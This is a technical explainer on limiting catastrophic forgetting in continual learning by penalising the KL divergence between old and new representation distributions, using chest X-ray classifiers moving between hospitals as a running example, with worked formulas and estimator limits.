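# Penalising the KL divergence between old and new representation distributions to limit forgetting

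## Sequential training, forgetting and the KL divergence

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from earlier data when it trains on new data. Continual learning, the field that studies this problem, deals with data that arrive in stages and change from stage to stage. One remedy is to add a term to the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) during the new stage. This term grows as the distribution of the network's internal features moves away from an earlier distribution. The features are the numbers the network computes from an input, such as an image or a sentence, before it produces an answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, from information theory, is one measure of the difference between the two distributions.

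### A classifier that moves between two hospitals

A network that reads chest X-rays, for example, has two parts. The encoder, usually many layers deep, turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called the representation. The head, often a single layer, turns z into an output, here a probability for each disease. Training adjusts the weights of both parts together, and z comes to contain features that help with diagnosis, though nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Encoding every scan in a hospital's archive produces a cloud of points, one per scan. The representation distribution is the probability distribution these points are drawn from.

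Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020), in *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, trained a standard image network on one hospital's scans and then on another's. The first set, ChestX-ray14, holds 112,120 images from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. The second, MIMIC-CXR, supplied 226,483 images from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random scan with a given disease above a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's average AUC on the first hospital's scans fell from 0.8106 after the first stage to 0.7708 after the second. During the second stage, its AUC for an enlarged heart on the second hospital's scans rose from 0.7603 to 0.8305.

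The loss of four hundredths is an average, and hernia did much worse. Its score on the old scans ended at 0.61, against 0.92 for a network trained on both hospitals' scans together. Hernia scores vary from run to run, but by much less than this gap (the standard deviation was 0.07). The head's weights for hernia received no training signal from the second hospital, because its labels do not include hernia and Lenga and colleagues computed the training loss only on labels that the current hospital had. Most likely, the encoder changed and the old hernia weights were applied to altered features, which is the failure that penalties on representations are meant to prevent.

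### Why new data damage old performance

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. Each step subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient g_new, the direction in which the loss on the new data rises fastest. If g_old is the corresponding gradient for the old data, the step changes the old loss by approximately

−η ⟨g_new, g_old⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. When the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the product is positive and both losses fall. When they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use this sign as a test of whether an update will harm an earlier task. Plain training on new data has no such test. The old loss is not in the objective, so the optimiser takes the harmful step as readily as the harmless one.

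Researchers knew early on that some interference would occur, but expected it to be minor. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small updates on old tasks would mostly cancel out. Three years later McCloskey and Cohen showed otherwise, in an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). Once a network had thoroughly learned 17 addition facts involving the number one, they trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. Within five learning trials, its accuracy on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero.

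French explains forgetting geometrically. A trained network is a point in the space of all possible weight settings, and learning something new moves that point. Even a very small move can ruin earlier learning, because the old loss rises sharply at some places in the space, which French calls weight cliffs.

Networks forget earlier tasks even when they have enough capacity to learn all of them. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a small network learned twenty tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different fixed angle. When the data from all twenty tasks were shuffled together, five passes gave an average accuracy of 0.89. When the tasks came one after another, the same network reached 0.43 with the same number of passes. A single pass through each task in sequence gave 0.53, so the extra training lowered accuracy. The chest X-ray network also had enough capacity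 for both hospitals, since joint training brought it to 0.8189 on the first and 0.8256 on the second.

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) show in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* that forgetting explains only part of the gap between joint and sequential training. They stored a frozen copy of the encoder after every stage and gave a simple classifier the features from all the copies at once, so that no features from any stage were lost. In a small demonstration, the first stage sorted clean digits into odd and even, the second sorted noisy digits into small and large, and the test was to sort noisy digits into odd and even. The stored copies did better than plain sequential training but worse than a network trained on both data sets together. Some useful features apparently emerge only when a network trains on the data sets together, so even a penalty that preserved old features perfectly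 would not supply them.

### Stability and plasticity

A learner needs plasticity, the ability to take in new material, and stability, the ability to keep the old. Both depend on the same weights. Chen and Liu (2018) describe the simplest options in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Freezing the encoder and training only a new head keeps performance good on the old data but gives middling performance on the new. Fine-tuning, which updates the encoder on the new data, performs well on that data but badly on the old. Joint training does well on both but requires all of the old data, which a hospital may have no legal right to pass on.

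A penalty with an adjustable coefficient λ lets the designer choose a setting between a frozen encoder and an unconstrained one, but it is easy to choose a poor value. When Si and Qin (2026) strongly penalised weight changes in an image classifier in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, its representations hardly moved and it learned later tasks poorly.

### A new source of images, or new classes

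What a network must do with new data depends on the setting. In what van de Ven and colleagues call domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same and the inputs change. Such changes are constant in radiology because scanners and acquisition protocols differ between sites. *What is Wrong with Continual Learning in Medical Image Segmentation?* (2020) names both as common sources of the shift. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows, and the network must also distinguish classes that it never saw together. Task-incremental learning is easier because the network knows which task each input belongs to and can keep a separate head for each task.

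A pure change of domain changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, classifies this as covariate shift and distinguishes it from concept shift, in which the same input gets a different label.

Real cases can combine several kinds of shift. The two chest X-ray datasets share seven findings and each has seven others, so the second training stage introduced a new domain and new classes at once. There may also have been some concept shift, because different software extracted each dataset's labels from the radiologists' reports, and Lenga and colleagues had to assume that findings with matching names were comparable.

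If only the scanner has changed, pneumonia cases from both hospitals can reasonably occupy the same region of feature space, so a penalty that keeps new features close to old ones may do little harm. A disease the network was not trained on has no existing region in that space, so the same penalty may interfere more with learning it.

### How to measure forgetting

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy on an old task between the end of its own training and some later moment. For a sequence of T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato collect the results in a table R, whose entry R(i, j) is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer is the mean change on the earlier tasks:

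BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (R(T, i) − R(i, i)), summed over i = 1, …, T − 1

A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks. With two hospitals there is only one term, 0.7708 − 0.8106, or about −0.04.

The amount of forgetting varies widely even within one kind of problem. In *SegReg*, Vaish, Ranem and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline organs on scans from one site or scanner after another. They scored the networks by Dice, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 100. Plain sequential training gave a backward transfer of −5.0 points for the heart, −8.1 for the prostate and −32.7 for the hippocampus.

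A fair comparison needs the average accuracy, the backward transfer, and the accuracy on each task immediately after its own training, which measures plasticity. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% and then 0%. Backward transfer separates these two, but a network that never learns anything also has a backward transfer of zero. In the rotated-digit experiment, twenty separate small networks, one per angle, forgot nothing and still averaged only 0.67.

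Low accuracy can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. French describes networks that failed every test on their old material but then relearned it very quickly, which suggests that much of it was still in the weights. Other networks did not show this faster relearning.

### The KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

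with the sum running over all outcomes x. For continuous quantities such as feature vectors, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. In words: draw outcomes from p, note for each the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under p than under q, and take the average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that one feature in z can only be off or on, like a coin. Under the old encoder it is on for half of the scans, so the old distribution is (0.5, 0.5). After new training it is on for a tenth of them, and the new distribution is (0.9, 0.1). Then

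KL(old‖new) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

KL(new‖old) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of its arguments changes its value. If the new training switches the feature off permanently, the new distribution becomes (1, 0). KL(new‖old) then rises to ln 2, about 0.69, while KL(old‖new) becomes infinite, because an outcome with positive probability under the old distribution has zero probability under the new one. KL(old‖new) is called the forward KL and KL(new‖old) the reverse KL. Used as penalties, they discourage different changes.

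Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect the general properties of the KL divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It also obeys the data-processing inequality, which means that passing both distributions through the same map cannot increase the divergence between them. A head is such a map, so as long as it stays fixed, the KL between the old and new output distributions is no larger than the KL between the old and new representation distributions. This bound applies to the distribution of outputs over the whole dataset, so the output for an individual scan can still change even when the KL is small.

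### Where the penalty belongs among the defences

Most methods for limiting forgetting fall into a few families. Replay mixes stored or generated old examples into the new training data. Penalties on weights, such as elastic weight consolidation, discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Penalties on outputs, such as learning without forgetting, discourage changes to the earlier model's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Penalties on representations do the same at a layer before the head. Van de Ven and colleagues group the last two as functional regularisation, since both constrain what the network computes without constraining individual weights.

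The KL penalty on representations belongs to the last family. In its general form the training objective is

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL between old and new representation distributions

with the KL taken in either direction. Many of its relatives simply compare two feature vectors for the same scan, one from the old encoder and one from the new, and penalise the distance between them. The KL version compares probability distributions, which may describe a whole archive or, if the encoder is probabilistic, a single scan.

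Vaish and colleagues write the drift over a sequence of stages as a sum of terms KL(q_t‖q_{t−1}), where q_t is the representation distribution at stage t. They do not minimise this sum directly, because evaluating it requires the distributions from past stages, which are unavailable without stored data or stored models. Any working method therefore needs an anchor to stand in for the old distribution while training continues. The anchor can be a frozen copy of the earlier model, a set of saved statistics or, as in SegReg, a fixed distribution chosen in advance.

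## Which two distributions are being compared

A representation distribution depends on the data and on the encoder, and both can change from one training stage to the next. In the notation of Vaish and colleagues, stage t supplies inputs x with distribution p_t(x), and the encoder f maps them to representations z = f(x), which have the distribution

q_t(z) = ∫ p_t(x) δ(z − f(x)) dx

where δ, the Dirac delta, puts all its probability on a single point. In words, the probability of a region of feature space under q_t is the share of stage-t inputs that land there. The drift over T stages is

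R_T = Σ KL(q_t‖q_{t−1}), summed over t = 2, …, T

The definition of q_t can be read in two ways, which lead to different penalties. Its encoder has no stage index, so the literal reading is that a single encoder processes the data of every stage. But Vaish and colleagues use R_T to describe a network that keeps training, in which q_t comes from the encoder as it was at stage t.

### Two data sets and two encoders

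After the move between hospitals, there are two sets of scans and two encoders, one saved at the end of the old stage and one now in training, so at least three comparisons are possible.

| Comparison | Data | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Old against new | One encoder for both |
| Anchoring | The same inputs on both sides | Old against new |
| R_T with a changing encoder | Old against new | Old against new |

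Alignment comes from domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled data in one domain and must then work on unlabelled data from another. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, send both domains through the same encoder and prove a limit on the loss in the unlabelled one. With "old" for the labelled domain and "new" for the unlabelled one, it reads

loss on new ≤ loss on old + (M/√2) × √( KL(new‖old) for z + average KL(new‖old) for y given z )

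where M is the largest loss that any single example can have. Inside the root, one term compares the distributions of representations and the other compares the labels that go with a given representation. Without labels for the new domain, training can only reduce the former. Continual learning usually has the opposite problem, since the new scans have labels and the old scans are the ones at risk. The inequality still holds with the domains exchanged, and then limits the loss on old data.

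Anchoring compares the old and new encoders' representations of the same inputs. For example, *Geometry of Forgetting* (Kazanskii, 2026) records how far each sample's representation moves from one training epoch to the next. Old scans are the natural inputs for anchoring, but the first hospital may not have released any, so a common substitute is to run new scans through both encoders.

*A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (Shi and Wang, 2023) shows the effect of this substitution with two upper bounds on the new model's error on old data. The first is the old model's error on that data plus the rate at which the two models disagree on it. The second measures disagreement on new data instead, and adds half the divergence between the old and new inputs. This divergence is large when some pair of classifiers from the model's family disagrees much more often on one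 hospital's scans than on the other's. So anchoring on new scans protects old performance only to the extent that the two hospitals' scans are similar. Shi and Wang then measure the divergence on representations and train the encoder to reduce it, which combines alignment and anchoring in one objective.

The choice of inputs matters. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a large language model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. One version updated only a built-in lookup table indexed by short sequences of tokens. Another kept training one small set of add-on weights, and a third trained a new set for each language and merged it into the model. On general maths and code inputs, the representations moved by an average of 21% in the lookup-table version, 68% with the shared add-on weights and 50% with the merged ones. Yet the lookup-table version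 forgot about as much as the one with shared weights. Loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.31 with the lookup table, 0.30 with the shared weights and only 0.16 with merging.

Drift on the old tasks' own inputs, measured from when the model had learned each task, did track forgetting. Its rank correlation with the rise in loss was 0.85 across 18 combinations of task and method, and 0.71 in a second model. These correlations come from one training run per model, and Wu measured distances between vectors, not KL. Still, they suggest that drift on arbitrary inputs is a poor substitute for drift on old ones.

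When the encoder changes, R_T does not take into account how the new encoder represents the old scans, although this determines how well the network still handles old patients. If the new scans have the same distribution under the new encoder as the old scans had under the old encoder, R_T is zero no matter how the new encoder represents the old scans. R_T can also be positive when the network has not changed. If training never resumes, and a feature that was on for half of the old scans is on for a tenth of the new ones, R_T is 0.37 nats, as in the coin example, even though no weights have changed.

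Adding up the stages causes a further difficulty. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, the general formula in *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) reduces to

KL = (distance between the means)² / (2σ²)

Ten moves of length 1 in the same direction, with unit variance, each add half a nat to R_T, for a total of 5. The KL between the starting point and the end point is 10²/2, or 50. Moves that go back and forth have the reverse effect, because R_T grows while the distribution ends up near where it started. In Wu's lookup-table version, the squared drift on maths inputs after seven tasks was 15% of the sum of the squared changes per task. A penalty on successive stages and a penalty on the distance from the first stage can therefore rank the same two training runs differently.

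### Archives, classes and single scans

A marginal distribution describes the points from a whole archive together, without recording which scan each point came from. A per-input distribution describes the possible representations of a single scan, so it requires a probabilistic encoder. An ordinary encoder gives each scan one point, and the KL between two different points is infinite. The encoder of Nguyen and colleagues outputs a mean and a variance for every feature, which gives each scan its own small Gaussian. When the Gaussians have equal, fixed variance, the formula above makes the per-input KL a constant multiple of the squared distance between their means, so it matches the distance penalties that ordinary encoders use.

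When the same inputs pass through both encoders, the two levels obey an inequality:

KL between marginals ≤ average KL per input

*Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) proves that the average per-input KL equals the KL between the mixtures plus remainders that are never negative. So if every scan's representation stays close to its old one, the mixture must also stay close to the old mixture. The converse fails, because scans can swap representations without changing the mixture. The inequality has no counterpart in alignment, where the two hospitals have different patients and their scans can't be paired.

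When the anchor is a fixed distribution r, the average per-input KL to r exceeds the marginal KL to r by the mutual information between x and z, which measures how much a representation reveals about its scan. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the same decomposition and calls the marginal the "aggregated posterior". If the per-input penalty reached zero, every scan would have the same distribution of representations, and no head could diagnose anything from them. The marginal penalty can reach zero while z still distinguishes every scan. SegReg pulls the pooled features towards a Gaussian, so it does not penalise this mutual information.

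A distribution can also describe a single class, which is broader than one scan but narrower than the whole archive. In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) store a mean and a covariance matrix for each class and discard the images. These stored Gaussians go out of date as the encoder trains, so the method uses only current data to learn a map from the old feature space to the new one, then applies that map to the Gaussians. A penalty would instead keep the encoder's features close to the stored Gaussians.

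Some methods apply KL(old‖new) to distributions over something other than representations. In *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026), the two distributions are over prompts, which are learned vectors that the network receives along with its input. The penalty keeps each prompt distribution close to its saved predecessor but does not directly constrain the features the network computes for old images.

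### Two classes that change places

Suppose that healthy scans have the representation z = −1 and pneumonia scans z = +1, that both are equally common, and that the head reports pneumonia whenever z is positive. Further training then swaps the two representations. Half of the scans are still at each value, so the marginal KL is 0 in both directions, but the accuracy of the unchanged head falls from 100% to 0%. Monitoring the overall rate of pneumonia reports would not reveal the failure either, because the head still reports pneumonia for half of the patients.

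Comparing the distributions for each input or each class detects the swap. If the encoder is probabilistic with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average per-input KL is 2²/(2 × 0.1²), or 200 nats, and the KL for each class is also 200 nats. For ordinary encoders, Kazanskii's measure divides feature space into regions and counts the samples that change region. In the swap, each region still holds half of the samples, but 100% of them have changed region. A comparison by class can still miss changes within a class, such as two patients with the same diagnosis trading places. This doesn't affect the diagnosis, but it could harm a later task that has to tell the patients apart.

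The damage in this example is easy to repair, because a head with its sign reversed would be right every time. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case of alignment in which no head can repair the damage. One domain has inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The other has inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. On the raw inputs, a classifier that assigns label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right. An encoder that adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so their marginals match perfectly. However, label 1 now covers the upper half of the interval in the first domain and the lower half in the second. A shared head is therefore wrong for one of the domains at every point, and its two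 error rates always add up to 1.

Training data may not reveal this failure. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that when one domain has no labels, nothing in the observed data distinguishes the best outcome there from the worst. Likewise, a network that has only the stored marginal of an old hospital's features can match that marginal and still reverse the old diagnoses. In the inequality of Nguyen and colleagues, all of this error falls in the term for labels given representations, which the marginal penalty does not constrain.

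### A shift that the head follows

A large KL can also be harmless. Suppose a single feature z has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and training raises it by 10 for every scan. The KL is then 10²/2 = 50 nats in either direction. If the head computes wz + b and training also lowers b by 10w, the output for each scan is w(z + 10) + b − 10w = wz + b, the same as before. A per-input comparison of the features would also show a large change, even though nothing has been forgotten.

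Wu writes the general relation for a layer that multiplies its input representations K by weights W. From stage i to a later stage t, its output changes by

K_i (W_t − W_i) + (K_t − K_i) W_t

where one term is the change of weights at the old representations and the other is the drift of the representations, read through the new weights. In the example the two cancel exactly (the constant b counts as a weight on an input that is always 1). No comparison of representations alone can detect the cancellation, because W does not appear in it.

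The head does not automatically adapt when the representation changes. In the X-ray experiment, the hernia weights could not adapt because they had no training signal. Replay supplies such a signal for old tasks. According to *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), it lets later layers track changes in earlier ones. Si and Qin observed networks that could still perform their earlier tasks under replay while their representations drifted.

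A large KL does not always cause errors, even with a frozen head. If the head gives no weight to one of the features, that feature can shift by 10 standard deviations without changing any output. Similarly, if tight clusters at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, both move up by 0.1, the marginal KL is again about 50 nats, yet a head with its threshold at 0 still classifies every scan correctly. The KL measures the shift relative to the spread of the features, whereas the head's decisions depend on the distance to the threshold. Kazanskii proves that a correct prediction can become wrong only if the displacement of the sample, times the steepest rate at which the head's margin changes with z, plus the change in the head itself, is at least as large as the original margin. Forgetting therefore requires displacement or a change in the head, but neither is sufficient.

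### A new disease needs room

Suppose the old data contain two diseases, in separate regions of feature space, and the new data contain both plus a third, all equally common. A useful encoder gives the third disease its own region. That region is empty under the old distribution, so KL(new‖old), the direction used in R_T, is infinite. With Gaussian tails, the divergence is finite but still large. The penalty can reach zero only if the encoder maps the third disease into the regions of the other two, where the head cannot tell it apart from them.

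Freezing the encoder does not solve the problem. Rypeść and colleagues trained an image network on ten groups of classes in turn. When they froze the encoder after the first group, the stored class distributions stayed accurate, but classes from later groups overlapped in feature space. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021) found in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* that when nothing is frozen, samples of new classes at first land close to old classes. The training loss then pushes the old classes away within a few steps, even with replay. Their remedy leaves the old classes out of the loss on incoming data, so that mostly the new classes move. An anchor on old samples has a similar aim, and it leaves the empty parts of feature space available.

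Alignment can cause errors when the diseases become more or less common, even if no new disease appears. Suppose pneumonia accounts for half of the old scans and a tenth of the new ones. If the two marginals match perfectly, a shared head reports pneumonia equally often at both hospitals, although the true rates differ by 0.4. Its error rates at the two hospitals must therefore add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser bound that also covers imperfect alignment, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. For these proportions and perfect alignment, it guarantees only that the total error is at least 0.07. When the label proportions differ, this bound rises as the marginals get closer. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore describes marginal alignment as fundamentally flawed in that setting.

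Suppose instead that the encoder represents healthy scans and pneumonia scans as it did before, and only their proportions have changed. If the classes do not overlap, the marginal KL(new‖old) is again 0.37 nats. A penalty on the marginal would push the encoder away from a solution with no flaw. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) states more generally that when label proportions differ, no encoder can match both the marginals and the distributions within each class.

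### Which comparison suits which change

A model can forget even when the marginal KL is small, as the swap shows, and can retain what it learned even when the marginal KL is large, as the shift shows. The marginal KL is informative only under conditions that depend on what has changed between the stages, and these conditions can't be verified from the KL itself.

Marginal alignment suits a new scanner at a hospital with the same mix of diseases, where labels on the new data help keep different classes from being matched to each other. If the mix has changed, the distributions should be compared class by class, or the old scans should be reweighted so that both sides have the same proportions of each disease. If new classes are added, the penalty should be anchored on old inputs or on stored statistics of the old classes, because neither pushes the new classes to resemble old ones. Without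 old inputs, anchoring on new scans is a reasonable substitute after a mild change of scanner, but a doubtful one after a switch to another kind of image.

R_T with a changing encoder does not measure forgetting well in any of these cases, because it mixes the change in the patients with the change in the network. It is most useful when the data distribution stays the same from stage to stage, because any increase then comes from the encoder. Concept shift needs separate treatment. If a hospital revises its criteria for a diagnosis, the old scans may keep their representations, but the head has to label some of them differently, so the drop in performance on the old labels is an intended result of training.

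## How the penalty is computed during training

Each training step has to compute the penalty and its gradient with respect to the encoder's weights. This is easy when both distributions are Gaussians with known parameters. For an ordinary encoder with hundreds of features and no access to old data, the penalty has to be approximated, and each approximation has a drawback.

### One training step

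Suppose the chest X-ray network has moved to the second hospital, and the designer has kept a frozen copy of the old encoder. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of, say, 64 labelled scans. The current encoder turns them into representations, the head turns these into disease probabilities, and comparing the probabilities with the labels gives the task loss.
2. Obtain the anchor's distribution, either by running scans through the frozen copy or by loading a stored mean and covariance.
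3. Estimate the KL between the current distribution and the anchor's.
4. Multiply the KL by its weight β (the λ of the general objective) and add it to the task loss.
5. Compute the gradient of the sum and update the weights.

The head's gradient comes from the task loss alone, because the KL depends only on layers before the head. The encoder's gradient comes from both the task loss and the KL penalty, and the frozen copy receives no updates. When the penalty is used for alignment, old and new scans both pass through the current encoder, so the penalty changes both sets of representations. Some methods also have to block gradients. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* trains a small network to map old features to new ones, and performance dropped sharply when that network's gradient could reach the encoder.

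At the start of the stage, the current encoder is identical to the frozen copy, so the KL is zero if the same scans pass through both. Its gradient is also zero, because zero is the KL's minimum. The task loss alone therefore determines the first update, and the penalty affects updates only after the encoder has changed.

The age of the anchor matters for the same reason. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* replaces its saved distributions after every training step, so its penalty compares each prompt distribution with the version from one update earlier. Like R_T, this penalises each step but does not limit how far the distribution moves in total.

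The weight β has no natural scale. For independent features the KL is a sum over features, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each feature gives a KL of 0.08 nats with 16 features and 3.84 nats with 768. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 0.3 for images of digits and tried values between 0.001 and 0.1 for harder image sets. The prompt method uses 10⁻⁶. On a sequence of ten image tasks, its forgetting was 4.02 points and its final accuracy 79.80% with no penalty, compared with 2.91 points and 80.35% at 10⁻⁶, and 2.52 points and 79.75% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Accuracy varied by about 0.3 points between repeated runs at the chosen weight of 10⁻⁶, so the fall in forgetting is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

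### The formula for two Gaussians

For Gaussians p and q in d dimensions, with means μ and covariance matrices Σ, the KL has a closed form:

KL(p‖q) = ½ [ tr(Σ_q⁻¹ Σ_p) + (μ_q − μ_p)ᵀ Σ_q⁻¹ (μ_q − μ_p) − d + ln(det Σ_q / det Σ_p) ]

The trace and the logarithm compare the spreads of the two distributions. The middle term is the squared distance between the means, measured relative to the spread of q. With a single feature the formula becomes

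KL(p‖q) = ln(σ_q/σ_p) + (σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²) / (2σ_q²) − ½

Suppose a feature had mean 0 and variance 1 under the old encoder, and has mean 1 and variance 4 under the new one. Then

reverse KL(new‖old) = ln(1/2) + (4 + 1)/2 − ½ ≈ 1.31 nats

forward KL(old‖new) = ln 2 + (1 + 1)/8 − ½ ≈ 0.44 nats

The penalty for the same change is therefore about three times as large in the reverse direction, mostly because that direction divides by the old variance of 1, whereas the forward direction divides by the new variance of 4.

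The formula also gives the gradient for each scan. Let the new Gaussian have the mean μ and variance σ² of the current batch of B features. The derivative of the reverse KL with respect to one feature value z is then

(1/B) × [ z − (z − μ)/σ² ]

Gradient descent moves z in the direction opposite to the derivative. The term z pulls each point towards the old mean of 0, and the other term pushes it away from the batch mean, which keeps the points from collapsing into one. With μ = 1 and σ² = 4, a scan at z = 5 has a derivative of 4/B and moves down, while a scan at z = −3 has a derivative of −2/B and moves up. The penalty acts on each scan through the statistics of the whole batch, so computing it does not require that scan's position under the old encoder.

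### Squared error as a special case

Many continual-learning methods never mention KL and simply penalise the squared distance between old and new feature vectors. This amounts to a per-input KL with equal, fixed variances. If the old encoder maps a scan to a and the new one maps it to b, with variance σ² in every direction around each, the trace term in the Gaussian formula cancels the −d, the logarithm is zero, and what remains is

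KL = ‖a − b‖² / (2σ²)

in both directions. Training with β times this KL is the same as training with a squared-error penalty of weight β/(2σ²), so only the ratio β/σ² matters.

*Spread Divergence* (2018) derives the same expression by adding the same Gaussian noise to two points. The equivalence holds for individual scans but not for the marginal distribution of an archive.

If the encoder also learns its variances, the equivalence no longer holds. For two means that are 1 apart, the KL divergence is 50 nats when both distributions have σ = 0.1, but only 0.5 nats when both have σ = 1. An encoder that controls both variances, as in alignment, can therefore lower the penalty by making its features noisier without moving the means. The task loss discourages this because noisy features make the labels harder to predict.

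Squared error is often stricter than necessary, since it also penalises changes that a head could adapt to. Rypeść and colleagues pass the new features through a small trainable network before comparing them with the old ones. The encoder can then rearrange its features with little penalty, as long as this network can still recover the old features from them. The penalty does not protect an old head attached directly to the new features from this rearrangement.

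### Treating a batch as a mixture

A marginal distribution over a whole archive is rarely a single Gaussian. It usually has several clusters, for example one per disease. Nguyen and colleagues avoid choosing a shape for it. Their probabilistic encoder gives every scan its own small Gaussian, and the average of these Gaussians over a batch approximates the marginal density:

p̂(z) = (1/B) × Σ N(z; μ(x_i), σ²(x_i)), summed over the B scans in the batch

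One such mixture comes from a batch of old data and another from a batch of new data. The encoder then draws one representation z_i for each new scan, by adding random noise of the right size to the mean, so that gradients can pass through both the mean and the variance. The estimate of the reverse KL is

(1/B) × Σ [ ln p̂_new(z_i) − ln p̂_old(z_i) ]

The estimator requires no extra network, only the Gaussian density for each pair of a sampled point and a scan. The average would be unbiased if the two densities were known exactly. It is biased because they are estimated from the batch, and the logarithm of an estimated density is not correct on average. The estimator is still consistent, so it approaches the true value as the batch grows.

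The bias can be large. Suppose both batches come from the same distribution, so the true KL is zero, but the scans lie far apart in feature space. Each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the nearest old scan to each new one is 1 away. Every z_i is then close to the centre of its own Gaussian in the new mixture but ten standard deviations from the nearest centre in the old one, so the estimate is about 50 nats. Larger batches reduce the error because they contain closer neighbours.

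Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by adapting a classifier from upright digits to digits rotated by 45 degrees. Accuracy on the rotated digits was 93.4% with batches of 256 or 128, 93.3% with 64 and 89.5% with 32. The bias evidently did little harm with batches of 64 or more, at least with only ten classes. A batch of 64 contains about six examples of each digit, but with 200 classes it would contain no examples of most classes. The test did not measure how accurate the KL estimates themselves were.

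Without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee from a small batch that the KL is large. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider KL(p‖q) when p is known completely and q only through N samples. They prove that no lower bound on the KL that holds with high confidence for all distributions can exceed ln N. Their argument replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The KL from p to this mixture is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture include no draws from p, so they look exactly like samples from q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit when both distributions are known only from samples.

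With a stored old distribution and a batch of 64 new scans, a forward KL above ln 64, or 4.2 nats, can't be certified. A batch of 256 raises the limit only to 5.5 nats. Formulas that assume a Gaussian shape can return much larger values, but those values depend on that assumption. A penalty can still be useful without an accurate value, as long as its gradient usually moves the encoder in a helpful direction, but its value is a poor basis for statements such as "the representation has drifted by 30 nats".

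When there are many features, adding data reduces the estimation error very slowly. According to *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020), the worst-case squared error of any estimator falls no faster than roughly N^(−2/d) for large N, ignoring smaller factors, where N is the number of samples and d is the number of features. At that rate, halving the squared error takes 256 times as much data with 16 features and 2³⁸⁴ times as much with 768.

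### Ordinary encoders have no density

The mixture method relies on a probabilistic encoder. Most encoders are deterministic, so two batches almost never share a point and the KL between them is infinite. Even unlimited scans might not solve this, because if the possible images vary in only a few ways, a deterministic encoder maps them onto a thin surface in feature space. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that the KL from a distribution on such a surface is infinite if the other distribution fills the whole space or lies on a surface that does not contain the first. A small movement of the surface can therefore make the KL jump from zero to infinity, and an infinite value provides no usable gradient.

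Adding noise makes the KL finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. For two points 1 apart, the KL is 50 nats at a noise level of 0.1 and 5 × 10¹¹ nats at 10⁻⁶. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) adds noise of 10⁻⁶ to its samples when estimating the KL between classes, and reports that the estimates hardly change below a noise level of about 10⁻³. If the classes do not overlap, the true KL grows without limit as the noise shrinks, so the stable estimates would reflect the limits of the estimator.

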